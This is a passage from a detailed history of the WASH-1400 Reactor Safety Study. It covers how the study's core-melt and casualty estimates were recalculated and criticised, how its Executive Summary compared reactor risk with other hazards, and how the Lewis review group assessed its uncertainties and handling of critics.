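| One draw for both valves | 1 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-5 | 100 |

The mean is seven times higher with one draw. In general, the ratio of the two means is exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of *q*. The ratio is about 1.6 for a well-known component with a factor of 3, and about 70 for a factor of 30, the widest the study used for its failure rates.

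The same effect appears when analysts add up accident sequences. The total can be more precise than the individual estimates, but this depends on their errors being unrelated. Suppose ten sequences contribute equally to the total, each with an uncertainty factor of 10. If their errors are independent, the factor for the total is only about 3, because estimates that are too high partly offset those that are too low. If all ten depend on the same uncertain pump failure rate, they are too high or too low together, and the factor stays at 10.

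Wilson and Hunt (2000), at a national laboratory in Idaho, disputed the correction. They argued that analysts misunderstood which data were correlated, and that treating them as correlated gave an overly conservative answer even where the definition applied. They thought treating the data as uncorrelated was more realistic and still conservative.

Whether to draw one failure rate for all the valves or a separate rate for each depends on what the spread in the rate represents. Separate draws make sense if the valves differ in quality, while a single draw is correct if they are all alike and the analyst does not know their common rate. In practice a distribution often mixes the two, and the answer lies between the rows of the table. Later guidance from EPRI, the industry's research institute, covers this "state-of-knowledge correlation" as part of meeting the US standard for probabilistic risk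 assessments.

### The industry's recalculation

EPRI had already criticised the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, when only the draft was out. Most of the original project staff at EPRI's contractor, Science Applications, had worked on the study, so they knew its weaknesses well but were not outsiders. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V* (Erdmann and Kelly, 1979) recounts that the reviewers listed 27 items they considered inadequately treated and tried to estimate the effect of each. Sabotage was the only one they thought impossible to quantify.

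After the Lewis group reported, the contractor used the items that still applied to the final version to work out a new central estimate and a new range. Five items changed the accident frequency:

| Item | Change |
|---|---|
| Learning curve | Median divided by 2 |
| Operator behaviour and human error | Median divided by 3 |
| Location of pipe breaks, and steam explosions | Median divided by 2 |
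| Extending two plants to 100, and evacuation | Uncertainty factor of 3 added |
| Inconsistencies in the analysis | Uncertainty factor of 10 added |

The three reductions multiply to 12. The two added factors combine, by the square-root formula, to about 13. Combining that with the study's original 5 gives

exp(√[(ln 5)² + (ln 13)²]) ≈ 20

A similar calculation widened the uncertainty factor for the size of the consequences from 4 to 15 and divided their median by 5. *WASH-1400: Quantifying the Uncertainties* (Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche, 1981) reports the same results for early deaths.

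On these figures, the central estimate for a core melt falls to one in 240,000 per reactor-year, with a range from about one in 4.8 million to one in 12,000. The new upper bound is lower than the study's, which was one in 4,000. EPRI could therefore accept that the study's range was too narrow and still argue that it had exaggerated the danger.

The wider range in this reply deserves more trust than the lower median. It was a concession against the industry's interest, made by people who knew the calculation firsthand. The lower median rests on three rounded judgments. The largest is the credit for operators, who would have hours to improvise in many accidents. The Lewis group agreed that this mattered but did not think anyone could quantify it. The comparison also excluded matters that arose after the 1975 review, such as the Browns Ferry fire, so no increase for fire offset the reductions.

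The reply also shows how easily the mean and the median get confused. Erdmann and Kelly wrote that the study's median was 12 times too high, but the abstract of the report they were summarising, EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1979), applies the factor of 12 to the mean. If the median falls by a factor of 12 while the uncertainty factor grows from 5 to 20, the mean falls by a factor of less than four, from 8 × 10^-5 to 2.2 × 10^-5.

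The same abstract describes the study's error bars as too small by a factor of 13. The 13 is the added uncertainty before it is combined with the original factor of 5. The combined factor is 20, not the 65 that a literal reading would give.

### The argument from operating experience

EPRI also argued that if core melts were much more common than the study estimated, some should have happened, or should soon happen, in the world's growing fleet of reactors. This argument did not depend on the list of 27 items. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the study's estimate with three sets of records: US commercial reactors, similar reactors worldwide, and the worldwide total plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the study's median could be too low by at most a factor of 4, and it disputed the Lewis group's claim that the error bounds were "greatly" understated.

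Four times the study's median is one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a melt. In 1978 the Lewis group counted about 300 reactor-years for large US commercial reactors and about 2,000 for the Navy, and it doubted that the naval record applied. Even if both records were included, the absence of melts ruled out only rates above about one in 770 reactor-years at that confidence, 26 times the study's median.

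EPRI reached a tighter limit by including expected future reactor operation. Erdmann and Kelly explain that the argument used the dates when reactors were expected to enter service to infer the core-melt rate for the rest of the century. This assumes that the clean record would continue, which is much of what the argument needs to establish. A future without melts would be consistent with the study's estimate, but nobody could count it as evidence in 1979. Erdmann and Kelly called the factor of 4 a "tentative conclusion".

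A clean record also limits only the average rate across the fleet, and some plants could be far worse than average, as in the example of the ten neglected reactors. And the record was less clean than people believed, since inspections in the 1980s showed that much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted in March 1979.

### How often experts' ranges miss the truth

Many of the study's inputs, and all of EPRI's corrections to its median, depended on experts' ability to judge how far wrong they might be. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested this ability in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, circulated in 1969 and published in 1982. They asked people, mostly business students, to estimate quantities such as import figures by giving ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the answer. About 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should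 have. After participants saw their results and tried new questions, the share was still about 23%.

Engineers who have worked with pumps for years have more in common with soil engineers than with students guessing at import figures. *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), by Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke, describes a test of seven prominent soil engineers. Each predicted how much more fill an embankment on soft clay would bear before it collapsed, and gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as intended and the errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in 128. But the engineers were all judging the same embankment, and one unusual property of the clay could have misled them all, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

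Weather forecasters do much better. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as the forecasters said they would. Forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, whereas engineers almost never see the rarest failures. The team was therefore most likely to be overconfident about the inputs for which it had the least data.

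If the study was even modestly overconfident, its uncertainty range should have been much wider. Suppose its central estimate was right, but its range, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true rate, had only a 75% chance. The proper uncertainty factor would then have been 10. If the chance was 60%, the factor would have been 23.

The same calculation with EPRI's uncertainty factor of 20, keeping the study's median, gives the original range about a 62% chance of containing the true core-melt rate. Using EPRI's lower median as well reduces that chance to about 30%, and most of the remaining probability lies below the range.

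## From core melt to deaths, and what the public was told

A risk estimate needs both the core-melt rate and the harm a melt would do. Rasmussen's team found that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, but the worst could kill thousands. To calculate the harm, the team had to estimate how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind would take it, how many people it would reach and how quickly they would leave.

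### From the plant to the public

The team first sorted accidents into release categories, nine for pressurised-water reactors and five for boiling-water reactors. Accidents in the same category released similar fractions of the core's iodine, caesium and other elements. If the molten core sank through the concrete floor, the soil would trap nearly everything except the gases, so the release would be small. If pressure burst the containment early, much more would escape. A later failure would release less, because radioactive particles settle on the walls and water sprays wash them out of the air while the containment holds.

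The team then used a computer model to simulate each release moving downwind, using weather records from many reactor sites and census counts of the people living around them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Executive Summary, the team calculated the health effects and probability of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The model kept the wind direction constant. The team thought this made its estimates of contaminated land too high, since a shifting wind would thin out the radioactivity and leave less land above the safety limit.

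WASH-1400 next modeled evacuation, using records of evacuations in other kinds of emergency. It assumed that in about a third of cases people would still be in the area when the radioactive cloud arrived.

In the last step, the team estimated the harm that the radiation doses would cause. A large dose within a short time destroys bone marrow and can kill within weeks. The team counted such deaths as early deaths if they occurred in the first year. A smaller dose causes no illness at the time but raises the chance of cancer later. The resulting deaths, called latent deaths, would come mostly between 10 and 40 years after the accident. The team also estimated early illnesses, thyroid disease, genetic defects, property damage and the area of contaminated land.

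### The worst accidents

The table gives the study's central estimates for early deaths. The last column divides each probability by the core-melt rate of one in 20,000.

| Early deaths | Chance per reactor-year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 170 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| About 3,300 (the largest) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

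The largest toll was so improbable because it required three unlikely conditions at once. Somewhat less than 10% of core melts would produce the largest release, the worst weather occurred less than 10% of the time, and fewer than 1% of the sectors around the plants were densely populated. Together, these made the chance of the largest toll after a core melt less than one in 10,000. These fractions do not depend on the core-melt rate, so if that rate were ten times too low, every probability in the table would be too.

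For the largest accident, WASH-1400 predicted 1,500 cancer deaths a year, or about 45,000 over 30 years, nearly 14 times the number of early deaths from acute radiation. It also predicted about 8,000 thyroid nodules a year, a third of them malignant, and 190 genetic defects a year in the first generation. The study suggested estimating the total number of genetic defects across all generations by assuming that this rate would last 150 years, which gives about 28,000. People would have to leave 290 square miles, and property damage would reach $14 billion.

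WASH-1400 usually gave the cancer figure as a yearly rate and compared it with the cancers that would occur anyway. The 1,500 deaths a year would occur among some 10 million people, of whom about 17,000 already died of cancer each year. The accident would raise that number by 9%, which the study judged too little to detect statistically. The number of deaths would be the same whether or not they could be detected, and the percentage is low partly because the radioactivity would reach so many people.

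### How much the assumptions mattered

The number of early deaths depended heavily on medical treatment. The lethal dose is usually defined as the dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days. The team put this at 340 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) with minimal care, 510 with careful supportive treatment and 1,050 with "heroic" measures such as bone marrow transplants. It used the middle figure, assuming that hospitals across the country would take in the victims. Lewis and colleagues thought this likely but noted that nobody had shown it could be done, or even planned it well. With minimal care, about three times as many people would die. Experts who assumed supportive treatment still put the lethal dose anywhere from 400 to 600 rads, a range wide enough to double or halve the death toll.

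Evacuation had a similar effect. Most of the early deaths came from the one-third of cases in which people left late, typically within four hours after the cloud arrived. The group thought late evacuation might well be the average case rather than the pessimistic one. If people always left late, early deaths would triple. This would mainly make bad outcomes more frequent, because the worst accident presumably already included a late evacuation. Minimal care would make each of those outcomes deadlier. If the two effects multiply, the expected number of early deaths rises ninefold, more than twice the team's stated uncertainty factor of 4.

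Other inputs had received hardly any scrutiny. Exploratory work by the physicist Jan Beyea suggested that early deaths at a given distance depended strongly on how high the hot cloud rose and how fast particles settled out of it. The draft attributed most early deaths to breathing in radioactive material, but the final report attributed few to it because the team had adopted lower figures for the dose from each breath and for the harm that dose caused. The new dose figures had apparently been calculated for the study, and the Lewis group knew of no review of them by the bodies that recommend radiation limits.

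The best human evidence on radiation and cancer came from large doses, such as those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but most people near a reactor accident would receive small doses over many years. The National Academy of Sciences had assumed in 1972 that risk rises in proportion to dose. The team's medical advisers accepted this only as an upper limit. They thought the body coped better with radiation that arrived slowly, and recommended counting slow, low doses at as little as a fifth of their size. This roughly halved the estimated number of cancers, but adding up the risk organ by organ roughly doubled it. The net result was about 100 cancer deaths per million person-rem, the total dose when a million people each receive one rem (a unit of dose that allows for biological effect).

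The team also had to decide how long the risk would last. It used an absolute-risk model, in which a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers per year, whatever the person's age. A relative-risk model, in which the dose raises the existing cancer rate by a fixed percentage, predicts more deaths because cancer becomes much more common with age, especially if the effect lasts for life. The data available in 1978 supported the absolute-risk model for leukaemia, whose risk seemed to decline after about 30 years, but the risk of many other cancers showed no decline. Most of the people in the main studies were still alive, so nobody could yet say which model was right.

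The figures below show how the alternatives would change the estimate of 45,000 cancer deaths in the study's largest accident. The multipliers come from the study and from Lewis and colleagues.

| Assumption | Multiplier | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Study's central estimate | 1 | 45,000 |
| Study's stated range | 1/6 to 3 | 7,500 to 135,000 |
| Relative risk lasting 30 years | 1.5 | 68,000 |
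| Relative risk lasting for life | 4 | 180,000 |
| Reviewers' upper limit | about 5 | 225,000 |
| The most the reviewers would allow | 10 | 450,000 |

The reviewers meant their limit to cover most of the disagreement among specialists, not to be a likely value. They were physicists and engineers and declined to choose between the two models. They objected that the medical advisers, though eminent, held too narrow a set of views, which made the stated range too narrow. A relative risk lasting for life was a respectable assumption, yet it gave a result outside that range.

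The draft had been much further off. A study group of the American Physical Society, which Lewis also chaired, reported in 1975 that the draft had badly underestimated latent cancers, chiefly because it allowed too little for long exposure to radioactive caesium on the ground. In its published replies to comments, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the draft had assumed the wrong rate for caesium weathering away. Correcting this error was the main reason the average number of latent cancers rose about sevenfold in the final report. The area needing decontamination grew by a factor of 5, and the area people would have to leave by a factor of 10. The draft had given error bands of a factor of 3 in each direction, so this one error was enough to put its cancer estimate well outside them.

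The area of land counted as contaminated also depended on a policy choice. The team assumed that people could stay in an urban area if their dose would not exceed 25 rem over 30 years. Raising the limit to 50 rem would cut the affected area to a quarter of its size and increase latent cancers by about 10%. Lowering it to 10 rem would make the area two and a half times as large and reduce latent cancers by about 10%. Officials choosing between 10 and 50 rem could therefore change the affected area tenfold with little effect on the number of deaths.

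The team paid less attention to water. It told critics that if strontium from a melted core seeped into a river flowing at 13,000 cubic feet per second, or about 3.2 × 10^10 litres a day, the concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues checked this against the study's own release rate of over 100 curies a day:

100 / (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^-9 curies per litre

The limit for drinking water was 3 × 10^-10, a tenth of that.

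### The Executive Summary

The full report was nearly a foot thick, and few people read it in detail. By far the most widely read part was the 12-page Executive Summary. The Lewis group considered it an interpretation for the public, written "in a generally soothing tone", rather than the usual summary of main findings for busy officials.

Its central comparisons grew out of the section that Commissioner Ramey had added to the study plan. Wellock quotes a staff description of that section, which noted that people accept daily risks from cars, airplanes, subways and elevators, and that many of these risks "are precisely known or can be computed".

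In the published version, three graphs plotted the size of accidents against their frequency. The nuclear curve, for 100 reactors, lay far below those for air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures, earthquakes and hurricanes, and close to the one for meteors. A table gave some of the same information in numbers:

| Event | 100 or more deaths, once in | 1,000 or more deaths, once in |
|---|---|---|
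| Air crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Explosion | 16 years | 120 years |
| Toxic gas | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
| 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1 million years |

Another table gave a person's yearly chance of dying in various kinds of accident. It was one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, one in 2 million for lightning and one in 5 billion for reactors.

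Officials planned to use the study's results well before they had them. James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, told industry leaders that the study would put WASH-740 in perspective for the public. After Rasmussen previewed his findings to Congress in 1973, Representative Craig Hosmer called the study one of the most significant things the Joint Committee had seen on reactor safety in years. The AEC added a statement to its environmental reviews that the study would address the probability of the most severe accidents, which helped the agency hold off the EPA. The trade press reported that the AEC was "counting rather heavily" on Rasmussen to confirm that reactors posed no undue risk.

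Lewis and colleagues wrote that people, whom they did not name, had misused the study after its publication to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, and that the Summary lent itself to this. Congressman Udall was concerned about the Summary, and in March 1977 he asked the NRC to convene a panel, including critics, to write a new one. The NRC instead commissioned the broader Lewis review. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Summary.

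### What was wrong with the comparisons

The most serious fault was that the graphs left out latent deaths, which made up most of the toll in a large accident. Their axes were labeled "Fatalities". A footnote to the text explained that these were deaths soon after the accident, but neither the notes under the graphs nor the tables did. Several reviewers of the draft had asked for the label "early fatalities". Lewis and colleagues called the lack of response "egregious".

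The team had a reason for leaving out latent deaths. Chemical leaks, fires and other accidents can also cause illness years later, but nobody had the data to estimate how much, so adding latent deaths only on the nuclear side would have been unfair. The Lewis group agreed that early and latent deaths should not simply be added together, but thought it just as wrong to omit the latent ones. The team could have drawn a second nuclear curve for latent deaths and explained that no equivalent existed for the other hazards.

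The omission made the Summary contradict itself. A yearly risk of one in 5 billion for each of the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor comes to 0.003 deaths a year. But another table put the expected number of deaths from reactors among those same people at 2 a year, nearly 700 times as many. The larger figure fits the study's other estimates only if it includes latent cancers over several decades, which the Summary did not mention.

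The curves also mixed different kinds of evidence. The country had had enough air crashes and hurricanes to estimate their risks by counting them. The reactor figures were calculated for accidents that had never happened, and reviewers later found problems with how the calculation treated shared causes and with accidents it left out. Wellock singles out this pairing of well-measured risks with highly uncertain ones as a main reason the Summary was criticized. The Summary's text said that some probabilities came from historical records and others from calculation, but the graphs made them look equally certain.

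Some of the non-nuclear curves were also partly guesswork. The estimate that an air crash would kill 1,000 people once in 2,000 years could not have come from experience, since powered flight was then about 70 years old. Reviewers had asked the team to correct the markings that showed where experience ended and extrapolation began, but it did not. Readers who took the whole curve as a record of past accidents would have thought the comparison much firmer than it was.

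The team also played down its uncertainty. To its credit, the final version included error ranges in notes to the comparison graphs, as the EPA had asked, giving a factor of 4 for the number of deaths and 5 for the probability. But the main text and tables gave single figures, and one in 5 billion looks like a precise result. The Summary discussed how likely a meltdown would be in 2000, with 1,000 reactors, but gave no number. Multiplying the study's estimate for one reactor by 1,000 gives one chance in 20 per year. The team objected that this would be invalid because later reactors would be safer. That was a reasonable hope, but the team had not calculated the risk of those reactors.

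Finally, the comparisons encouraged readers to conclude that the risk was acceptable. The Summary opened by describing the risk as "comparatively small", but said at the end of its introduction that the study had made no judgment on acceptability. The EPA's main reservation about the draft was that the graphs implied such a judgment, and it asked for more emphasis that they were only a first step. The team kept the graphs and replied that it had neither made nor implied a judgment, which it said should be left to a broader part of society.

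### The case for comparing risks

The comparisons served a regulatory purpose as well as public relations. They followed a 1969 proposal by Chauncey Starr, a UCLA dean, who wanted to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" Regulators could not avoid it, because no technology is free of risk and money spent making one ever safer could save more lives elsewhere. Starr used accident and disease records, and insurance tables on the value of a life, to work out how much risk people already accepted for a given benefit. By his calculations, nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. He thought that excessive caution among experts had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs".

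Rasmussen's team argued more modestly that a bare probability means little to most people because they have no experience of events that happen once in a million years, and that comparing it with a familiar hazard helps them judge it. This is a fair point, because someone who hears only that a reactor accident could kill 3,300 people has learned less than someone who also knows how unlikely it is.

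But two risks with the same number can differ in ways that people reasonably care about. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a limit on accident risk in 1967 and made it stricter for large releases, because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Lewis and colleagues added that cars, air travel and electricity differ in their benefits as well as their risks.

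They also quoted a passage from John Maynard Keynes on the naturalist Buffon, who thought that people could ignore any chance below one in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and such men did not worry about it. Keynes cited the historian Edward Gibbon's objection that few people would feel at ease if a public lottery were choosing someone to die at once and their name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. Part of the difference is that a healthy man of 56 knows his own chance is better than the average, whereas everyone in the lottery has an equal chance. People living near a reactor were closer to the lottery case, since their own health and caution did little to change the odds of a melt.

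The reviewers distinguished estimating a risk from judging it acceptable. Estimation is a technical job, even when it involves opinion, while acceptability depends on how people see the risk, whether they trust the regulator, and what else comes with the technology. For nuclear power, that included its cost, its environmental effects and the spread of nuclear weapons, none of which appeared on the graphs. The group thought the NRC should have published any comparison with other risks separately, though it conceded that even this was arguable. Separate publication would also have helped the technical review, because the comparisons drew critics into arguments about nuclear power in general, and few people could check the calculations to begin with.

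### One claim rewritten

The Summary's most memorable claim was that, with 100 reactors running, an accident killing 1,000 or more people had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the same as a meteor strike killing as many. The study's figures support a more complete description of the risk.

The Summary also described an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year. It would cause fewer than ten early deaths, so on the graphs it hardly registered. But it would cause about 170 cancer deaths a year, or roughly 5,000 over 30 years. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident at least that bad is one in 10,000 per year. Adding the study's stated uncertainties gives something like this:

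*With 100 reactors operating, there is about one chance in 10,000 per year of an accident that would eventually kill some 5,000 people, nearly all of them from cancer over the following decades. The chance could be as high as one in 2,000 or as low as one in 50,000, and the number of deaths could be anywhere from 850 to 15,000.*

By this count, accidents that kill 1,000 or more people are at least 100 times as likely as the Summary stated, and the comparison with meteors no longer holds. Reactors still compare well with most other hazards in the table. Hurricanes that kill 1,000 people are about 400 times as frequent as this accident, and explosions that kill as many are about 80 times as frequent. At the upper end of the range, though, the reactor accident is as likely as an air crash with 1,000 deaths. The reviewers thought even these ranges were too narrow, and their upper limit for cancer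 would raise the 5,000 deaths to about 25,000.

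## Outside review and the NRC's partial withdrawal in 1979

Anyone with the study's figures could have rewritten the Summary's claim, but checking those figures was much harder because no outside reviewer had as much time, staff or money as Rasmussen's team.

### Comments on the draft

The team sent the August 1974 draft to government agencies, manufacturers, utilities, environmental groups and critics of nuclear power. About 90 organisations and individuals replied, sending some 1,800 pages of comments. In the appendix of replies published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team explained that most of the comments needed no response. Some commenters had misread the draft, asked for work outside the study's charter, or disagreed without giving evidence. Others had asked for information that was already in the draft, apparently because the report was so long that they could not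 find it. The team saw no reason to change its results because of these requests, but they were an early sign that experts had trouble finding information in the report.

The EPA carried out one of the fuller reviews. With a contractor, Intermountain Technologies, it closely examined more than a dozen parts of the draft, and it sent its second set of comments in August 1975, two months before the final report appeared. It thought the draft's estimates of health effects were too low. The only other problem it found that might raise the overall risk much was the treatment of failed scrams in boiling-water reactors, which it thought could as much as double the total. The study team agreed that it had been too optimistic about operators starting the boron system, and raised its estimate of the chance that they would fail to do so from 3 in 100 to 1 in 10, which roughly tripled the probability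 of these accidents. Other corrections lowered other probabilities, and the estimated core-melt rate fell slightly, from 60 to 50 per million reactor-years.

Lewis's earlier study group at the American Physical Society was examining reactor safety in general and, according to the American Institute of Physics, did not review WASH-1400 as such. The group told the WASH-1400 team that it lacked the resources for an independent evaluation. It thought event trees and fault trees could show a reactor's relative strengths and weaknesses, but it had no confidence in the absolute probabilities.

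The team replied that its results depended less on fault trees than the physicists supposed. It calculated the frequency of most harmful accidents by multiplying five quantities:

frequency of the initiating event × chance that safety systems fail × chance that containment fails × chance of the weather × chance of the population exposed

WASH-1400 took its figures for the initiating event, the weather and the population from experience and measurements. It used fault trees only to estimate the probability that safety systems would fail, which was generally about one in 100. Containment failure contributed another factor of about one in 10, so the part of the calculation that rested on engineering analysis was a factor of only about one in 1,000.

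This answer is reasonable for a rare pipe break followed by a release over a city, but not for the frequent transients that dominated the risk at Peach Bottom. The low core-melt rate there depended on system failures having a probability of about one in a million.

The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were far more critical. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974), their joint report put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the study's prediction. Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an operations research analyst at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, wrote the report.

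The Union followed this with *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (1977), a 200-page critique of the final report. A team of 13 wrote it, with Kendall, Hubbard and Minor as the named contributors. *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) reported the critique's forecast that a large nuclear programme would cause more than 14,000 accidental deaths before 2000. Kendall expected one to three major accidents in that time. Douglas Cooper, an environmental physicist at Harvard, thought the critique overstated the danger.

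The two sides were far apart, as a rough calculation shows. If an average of 200 reactors had run for those 23 years, they would have accumulated 4,600 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any melt would have been about one in five, and most melts would have killed nobody outside the plant.

### Udall's request for a new summary

Congressman Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that many scientists were unhappy with the study, and that its supporters had used it to help pass the Price-Anderson law, which limited what companies had to pay after a nuclear accident. The AEC had planned a similar use from the start. In August 1972 its chairman told Congress that the study would provide a basis for recommendations on extending that law.

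Udall held an oversight hearing on 11 June 1976, which the House Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment published as *Reactor safety study (Rasmussen report)* (1976). Three days later he sent eleven questions to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, which answered seven in July. The panel called the fault-tree work valuable but said that nobody could judge the estimates for rare, severe accidents without better data.

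The NRC's panel answered the other four in December. It told Udall that checking the absolute results would take more than one group considerable effort over an extended period. It noted that analysts working independently often produced very different estimates of a complex system's reliability. Based on what it knew, the panel would have given the results a wider uncertainty than the study did, but it still thought that existing reactors posed no undue risk. Udall had also asked how well the final report took account of comments on the draft, and the panel replied that it did not have time to check this in detail.

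Twenty-one months before the Lewis group reported, the NRC therefore knew that its own advisers considered the stated uncertainty too small and had not checked how the team had handled its critics.

In January 1977 Udall's staff published its observations on the study. On 14 March he requested a new summary. He later explained that the existing one had given a misleading impression of how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were.

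The NRC refused on 4 April. Its chairman, Marcus Rowden, argued that the Summary expressed its writers' views, and that a second summary by someone else would not change that. He also thought a revision would obscure the fact that the study was a completed step in a developing field. He proposed an independent review of the comments on the final report and of later progress in risk assessment. His first argument has some merit, but the NRC had published the Summary and praised the study, so the public had reason to think the Summary expressed the agency's views too.

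Udall did not contest the refusal, but insisted that the review focus on what the study did and did not establish about reactor safety. This gave him more than the new summary he had asked for, which could have corrected the presentation without changing the calculation.

### The review group

The NRC assigned Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day and now headed the agency's research office, to find a chairman. Levine approached Lewis, and the two of them redrafted the charter and drew up the list of members. Lewis told Udall that he considered the Summary defective but thought rewriting it would be futile. He promised a responsible study but did not guarantee that it would support anyone's existing views.

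They deliberately chose a mixed group. Herbert Kouts had directed reactor safety research at the AEC and then at the NRC. Walter Loewenstein ran safety analysis at EPRI, the industry's research institute, and William Rowe was responsible for radiation programmes at the EPA. Frank von Hippel of Princeton University had criticised the study publicly. He and Robert Budnitz, of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, had served with Lewis in the Physical Society's group. The seventh member was Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

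The group's charter was to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess the comments on it and the responses to them, examine the current state of risk assessment, and advise the NRC on whether and how to use it. The members considered only the final report because they regarded the draft as history. Lewis had planned on about six months, but the group's twelve meetings ran from August 1977 to September 1978.

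The man who ran the study helped choose its reviewers, which was a weakness of the arrangement. A second conflict of interest arose in 1978, when Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis told the NRC's chairman that he knew how this would look but wanted Budnitz to stay in the review group. He called Budnitz an honourable man whose views helped to balance the group, and pointed out that other members, including himself, had past connections that people could question. He also noted that the job would begin after the review was due to end. But the review overran, and Budnitz worked for the NRC during the review's last month.

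There is little sign that these ties softened the group's report. The group criticised Levine's study severely, and Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the result. Agreement between a public critic of the study and an industry researcher is also more convincing than the same verdict from either side alone.

### Why the study was hard to check

Lewis and colleagues regarded peer review as the only way scientists and engineers can control the quality of technical work. They thought it could prove that work meets the normal standards of the field, but not that the work is right. A reviewer must be able to follow and repeat a calculation, and the group found that readers of WASH-1400 often could not.

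The report consisted of a main volume of about 150 pages, the Summary and eleven appendices, with no index. The group said that a reader trying to trace a calculation went from the main volume to one appendix and then another, and never quite reached the end. Nearly everyone who had worked with the report made the same complaint. The group said that readers had no reason to trust a calculation they could not trace, though it did not conclude that such a calculation was wrong.

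There were also few people to check the study. Much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, where, the Lewis group wrote, there were "surely some inhibitions" about reviewing it. Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final report, and many finished only in the three years after publication. Some comments first emerged in testimony to the group. Reviewers also spent some of their limited effort on the Summary's comparisons.

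The group found that the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded valid criticism. For example, the staff defended fault trees by presenting 50 comparisons of predicted and observed failure rates, all agreeing within a factor of 4. They did not mention that the successful predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component with a known rate. Critics had doubted whether fault trees could combine many failures in a large safety system. The comparisons hardly test this, so they support the study's system estimates much less than the staff suggested.

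One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final report. It is not clear how he reached 34, because he counted 14 deficiencies that the team had covered adequately in its replies and four that it had fixed by revision, which would leave 27, three of them improved. Even 27 would be more than half of the company's objections. The group quoted the count to illustrate how the team had responded to comments, and did not endorse the objections.

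The group was also scathing about many of the critics. It wrote that in debates over reactor safety, a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Commenters did not have to show expertise, find an error or offer a better analysis, and the serious comments were lost among the rest. Part of the NRC's staff had reacted with what the group called, at worst, a "siege mentality". The group accepted that people under both rational and irrational attack may struggle to tell the two apart, but thought the NRC would have gained by trying. Its main example of the staff's reaction was their long defence of the control-rod calculation.

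For future studies, the group recommended separating technical review from social commentary at the outset, allowing enough time for the review, and keeping supporting documents available to responsible reviewers.

### The quality-assurance memoranda

The most serious accusation against the team concerned its treatment of quality assurance, the inspections and audits meant to ensure that a plant matches its design. The Union's critique drew on two memoranda by E. Gilbert, a member of the study team. Gilbert wrote that the team could look only for evidence that manufacturers, plant owners and the AEC were doing this work adequately, or it could examine the defects that auditors had actually found. He recommended using the audits, but warned that they generally recorded only what was wrong, so an objective reader might suspect that the actual situation was worse.

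The team had also drafted a long section on quality assurance but left it out of the final report. The Union presented this as a case study of how the team dealt with awkward problems, and mostly let readers draw their own conclusions. Daniel Ford, its executive director, was more direct when he appeared before the Lewis group. He alleged that the team had deliberately avoided collecting information that might show that safety systems were unreliable, or that nobody could tell whether they were reliable, and he called for an investigation.

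The group interviewed Gilbert, corresponded with him and made further inquiries. The only new document it found in the files was another memorandum by Gilbert, which appeared to follow his own recommendation. The group concluded that the allegation of dishonesty was "without merit", because the team had rejected the dishonest approach. It also refused to treat the incident as evidence about the integrity of the whole study. But the group found it hard to understand how the team could have seriously considered collecting only favourable evidence, and said that this deserved "strong disapprobation".

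The explanations for the missing section are less satisfactory. The team said the section was not relevant to the task for which it had been written. Gilbert, however, told the group he thought the material showed how competent the government's inspectors were, but that opponents of nuclear power could use the same facts in damaging ways, and that Rasmussen and Levine had been right to omit it. If that was their reason, they withheld accurate information because of how readers might use it. The group distinguished omission from suppression and counted this as one of many omissions, made for various reasons.

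Gilbert's preferred approach also had a weakness, because he stated the conclusion before doing the work. He wanted to use the audits "to reach a finding" that the AEC had caught all the major defects and that they had been resolved, though the audit records could still have proved him wrong.

This suggests that concern about public reaction influenced what the team published, though none of it shows that the team falsified a result. The subject mattered, because the Lewis group itself found that serious failures of quality assurance had made the Browns Ferry fire worse.

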